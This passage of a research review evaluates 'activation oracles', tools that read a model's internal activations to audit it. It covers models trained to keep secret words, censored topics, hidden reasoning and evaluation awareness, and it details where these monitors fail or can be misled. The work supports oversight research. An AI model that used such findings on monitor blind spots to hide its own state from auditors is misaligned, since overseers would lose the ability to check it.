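| Secret word | 21% | 4% | Better |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | Worse |
| User's gender | Higher | Lower | Better |
| Bad advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Slightly better |

The 4% baseline is very weak. There were 20 secret words, so if the researchers tested each equally often, a method that always answered "gold" would score 5%. The oracle was best or tied for best on every task except the encoded instructions.

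In the last row, a score of 2 means only that the auditor named the topic of the training, such as risky finance. Anthropic's summary of the work gives "uncovering misalignment" as an example of what oracles can do, but only one of the six models gave a notable share of misaligned answers outside its topic (18%), so the other five had little general misalignment to uncover.

Karvonen and colleagues also made a version of PersonaQA with invented people whose facts don't fit their names. The oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time, though versions trained on fewer kinds of task did about as well.

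The researchers wrote two versions of each question for the secret-keeping tasks and used separate validation prompts to choose between them, which is good practice. The oracle's score also depended on the layer and tokens it read. For the secret word, reading a single token worked better than reading the whole prompt. The researchers acknowledge that an auditor without the answers would find it hard to choose which tokens to read.

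### Why the secret-word result holds up

The experiment's strongest feature is that the oracle's training came before the secret, so the oracle can't supply the word from memory.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) repeated the secret-word test on a larger scale in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They sent each of 20 target models the same 100 messages, such as "Hint me", and gave the oracle each model's activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before any reply. Only the activations differed between the 20 secret words. An oracle that ignored them, or used them only to reconstruct the prompt, would give the same answer for all 20 models and be right at most 5% of the time.

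| Model | Oracle answers freely | Oracle scores 20 candidate words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 6,000 answers but only 20 target models, and accuracy varied about tenfold from one word to another, so it is safer to treat the answers as 20 cases. Even then, someone guessing would get 10 or more of the 20 words right less than once in ten million attempts, so luck can't explain the results in the right-hand column.

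For three of the four oracles, the researchers picked the layer with the best accuracy on the task. Choosing the best of three layers can't produce results this far above 5%, but the choice could matter a great deal in a real audit. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle scored 6% at the middle layer. An auditor who read only that layer would have concluded there was nothing to find.

The right-hand column uses the design of the Concealed Information Test, in which the list of candidates is fixed in advance. When the oracle answered freely, almost all its mistakes were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". When it had to choose from the list in those same cases, it picked the right word between a third and half of the time. It had therefore extracted more information from the activations than its free answers showed. An auditor can use this method only if she can list the possible secrets.

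This is good evidence that the oracle reads something the prompt doesn't contain. It is less clear whether the oracle beats a good reader of the target's replies. In Cywiński and colleagues' first experiment, a language model that saw only the hints named the word more than half of the time, without a list of 20 to choose from. That experiment used different target models, so we can't rank the two methods by these figures, but they make it doubtful that an auditor who can get hints needs the oracle.

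An auditor also can't rely on the oracle's stated confidence. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave higher scores, on average, when it was wrong. Checking whether repeated answers agree works better. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per case on a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of the ten agreed in 19.4% of cases, and the shared answer was right in 94.3% of those cases.

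### Same words, different state

A secret word is unusually convenient to test for. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked the published oracles for Qwen 3 models questions closer to those a safety auditor would ask. About half of the answers to one set of 77 questions were too vague to be proved wrong.

Their cleanest test used pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target model wrote while working on both versions. The oracle received activations from the same words in each version and had to determine whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

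The oracle evidently wasn't using any difference between the activations, but there may have been no useful difference to find. If the target hadn't detected the gap, its activations might not represent it. A probe that could separate the two versions would show that the information was there and the oracle hadn't used it.

The arithmetic test has a similar weakness. The researchers gave the target a sum and asked the oracle for the answer before the target had written anything. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, for problems with answers as different as 138 and −8369. These answers were plainly invented, but the target may not yet have computed the result at the layer the oracle was reading. The researchers also note that the right number could have ranked high among the answers the oracle didn't give.

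In another test, the user's stated preference made the target change its answer, and the target then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning written when the user stated no preference, and its AUC was 0.60. With ten examples of each kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the oracle could be useless or fairly good at this task.

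Bauer and colleagues got an AUC of 0.83 from an oracle of the original kind on a similar task. Its yes-or-no answers were right only half the time because it usually answered "No" regardless of the question. They think this bias largely explains the earlier result from Jakkli and colleagues. But that result was also an AUC, which a constant bias toward "No" doesn't lower, so the small sample is at least as good an explanation.

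Other biases in an oracle's answers are easier to cancel out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the two options swapped, and averaging the results, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever option comes last.

The clearest failure was on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen models have learned about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre but often avoid discussing them. An oracle that reports the facts hasn't necessarily read them from the activations, because it was built from Qwen and had already learned them. The secret-word result was convincing because the oracle had not already learned the word. On the censored topics, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle on most of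 the three prompts the researchers tried. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations, apparently because its training had weakened Qwen's tendency to avoid the subject.

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a model was about to reverse itself partway through its written reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. When the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. In 15 cases, they then changed the earlier mistake but kept the same words at the positions where the oracle read the activations. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those words. The oracle was responding to the activations, but probably to traces of recent text in them.

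### Ten right answers against seven

Some of the results favoured the oracle. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target's activations, its writing barely changed. A language model reading the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The oracle was also better than a text-only reader at guessing the words before and after a passage. This second result is less impressive because the oracle had trained on that task, and it shows how capable the oracle is at text inversion.

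In a multiple-choice version of the question about reversals, the oracle scored 66% and a language model that saw only the same few words scored 47%. There were only 15 questions, so the 19-point gap is a difference of about three correct answers (roughly ten versus seven).

Both methods answered the same questions, so only the questions on which they differed can separate them. The best case for the oracle is that it got all seven of the language model's questions right, plus three more. If the methods were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to go either way, and the oracle would win all three with probability

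$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 12.5\%.$$

Any other way of arriving at ten and seven gives a higher probability. For example, if the oracle won four questions and lost one, the probability is 18.75%. So the result can't be significant at the 5% level, however the individual answers fell. If the true accuracies were 66% and 47%, a test would need about 100 questions to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

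The oracle beat chance. With four options, someone guessing at random would get ten or more of 15 right less than once in a thousand attempts. But the language model scored 47% after seeing little more than the word "Wait", which suggests that some of the answers could be guessed from the options alone.

### Improved oracles

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix some of these faults, and their most effective change was to the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from activations recorded during the first part. This rewards the oracle for detecting where the model's reasoning is going and makes reconstructing the earlier text less useful.

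*Building Better Activation Oracles* also introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes the secret words, missing information, and identical words from different contexts. On a scale where chance is zero, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The improved oracle was less vague and invented fewer details, but the researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal. The paper's conference abstract reports no substantial benefit from reading several layers, but the longer version attributes a gain of about 0.05 to reading five adjacent layers.

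Some of the earlier failures came from giving the oracle too few activations. On questions about why a model was about to reverse itself, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one token's activation and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when given the full text.

That reader had no special training for the task, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Bauer and colleagues describe a fairer comparison in a footnote. Early in the project, they trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, the oracle could still help locate information inside a model, but a monitor with access to the text would have little reason to use it.

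In tests, oracles trained on particular detection tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples can therefore use a linear probe, which needs less compute.

### When there is no earlier model

An auditor may not have a version of the model from before it acquired its secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much this matters. They made versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words, and trained oracles on these versions and on the original. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the word when the model gave hints and its secret-word training included no ordinary conversation.

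| Model used to train the oracle | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original, with no secret | 94% |
| One with a different secret word | 71% |
| One with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the suspect model did worst on the word it was supposed to find. Removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely again, so the information had reached the oracle, but training had stopped the oracle from outputting it.

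Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected the food preference but did detect the submarine fixation, and an oracle trained on a submarine model did the opposite. They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore a preference that is present in every training example and never affects the right answer.

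The 94% is probably too high for realistic secrets. It averages results from five kinds of prompt, one of them unrelated to the game, so the oracle must have found the word at least 70% of the time on unrelated prompts. Fornasiere and colleagues found that no oracle could find the word on such prompts with Gemma models trained mostly on ordinary conversation. Training only on the game seems to have left the word active all the time, the same flaw that Cywiński and colleagues corrected in their "gold" model. This flaw affects all three rows, so it doesn't explain the fall from 94% to 35%. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to refuse instead of giving hints, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

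### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Verbalizers would be most valuable if they could report reasoning that appears nowhere in the text. In July 2026, researchers tested whether they could do this on about 900 school competition problems. They made models answer immediately, then looked for a method and intermediate steps in the verbalizers' descriptions of the activations just before the answer.

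Most of the test used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without being asked a question. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right. Only 16% of the descriptions before those correct answers resembled a line of reasoning, and almost none of the descriptions before wrong answers did. Even the good descriptions might have been invented, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up descriptions from the problem alone, the activation could be reconstructed as accurately from the best of ten as from the real description.

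The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. When given activations from the problem's text, it wrote fluent solutions that reached the right answer. It seemed to do this just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so it was probably reconstructing the problem and solving it itself. These models may do little unwritten reasoning, which would limit what any verbalizer could find.

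### The claim against each requirement

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target holds a known secret | Researchers trained the words into the models, which give hints about them | Met for secret words; unconfirmed for missing information and arithmetic |
| The score beats chance | 53% to 65% with 20 candidates, against at most 5% without activations | Met |
| The oracle can't know the secret | Training came before the secret; on censored topics, the oracle already knew the facts | Met for secret words; failed for censored topics |
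| The answer depends on more than the nearby text | Identical prompts led to different secret words; identical phrases drew the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases | Met for secret words; failed for missing information |
| The oracle beats methods that use only inputs and outputs | It won on two of the three secret-keeping tasks; a text-only copy of Qwen matched it on most censored topics | Met on two tasks; failed on encoded instructions and censored topics |
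| The target uses what the oracle reports | These studies did not change the reported content inside the target to see whether its behaviour followed | Untested |
| The oracle works without a pre-secret model | Recovery fell from 94% to 35% | Failed |
| False alarms are rare | The oracle reported missing information in 59% of complete problems; every model in Torrielli and colleagues' test had a secret word | Failed for missing information; untested for secret words |
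| The oracle reports unwritten reasoning | It gave correct solutions even when the target's answer was badly wrong | Failed in the one test |
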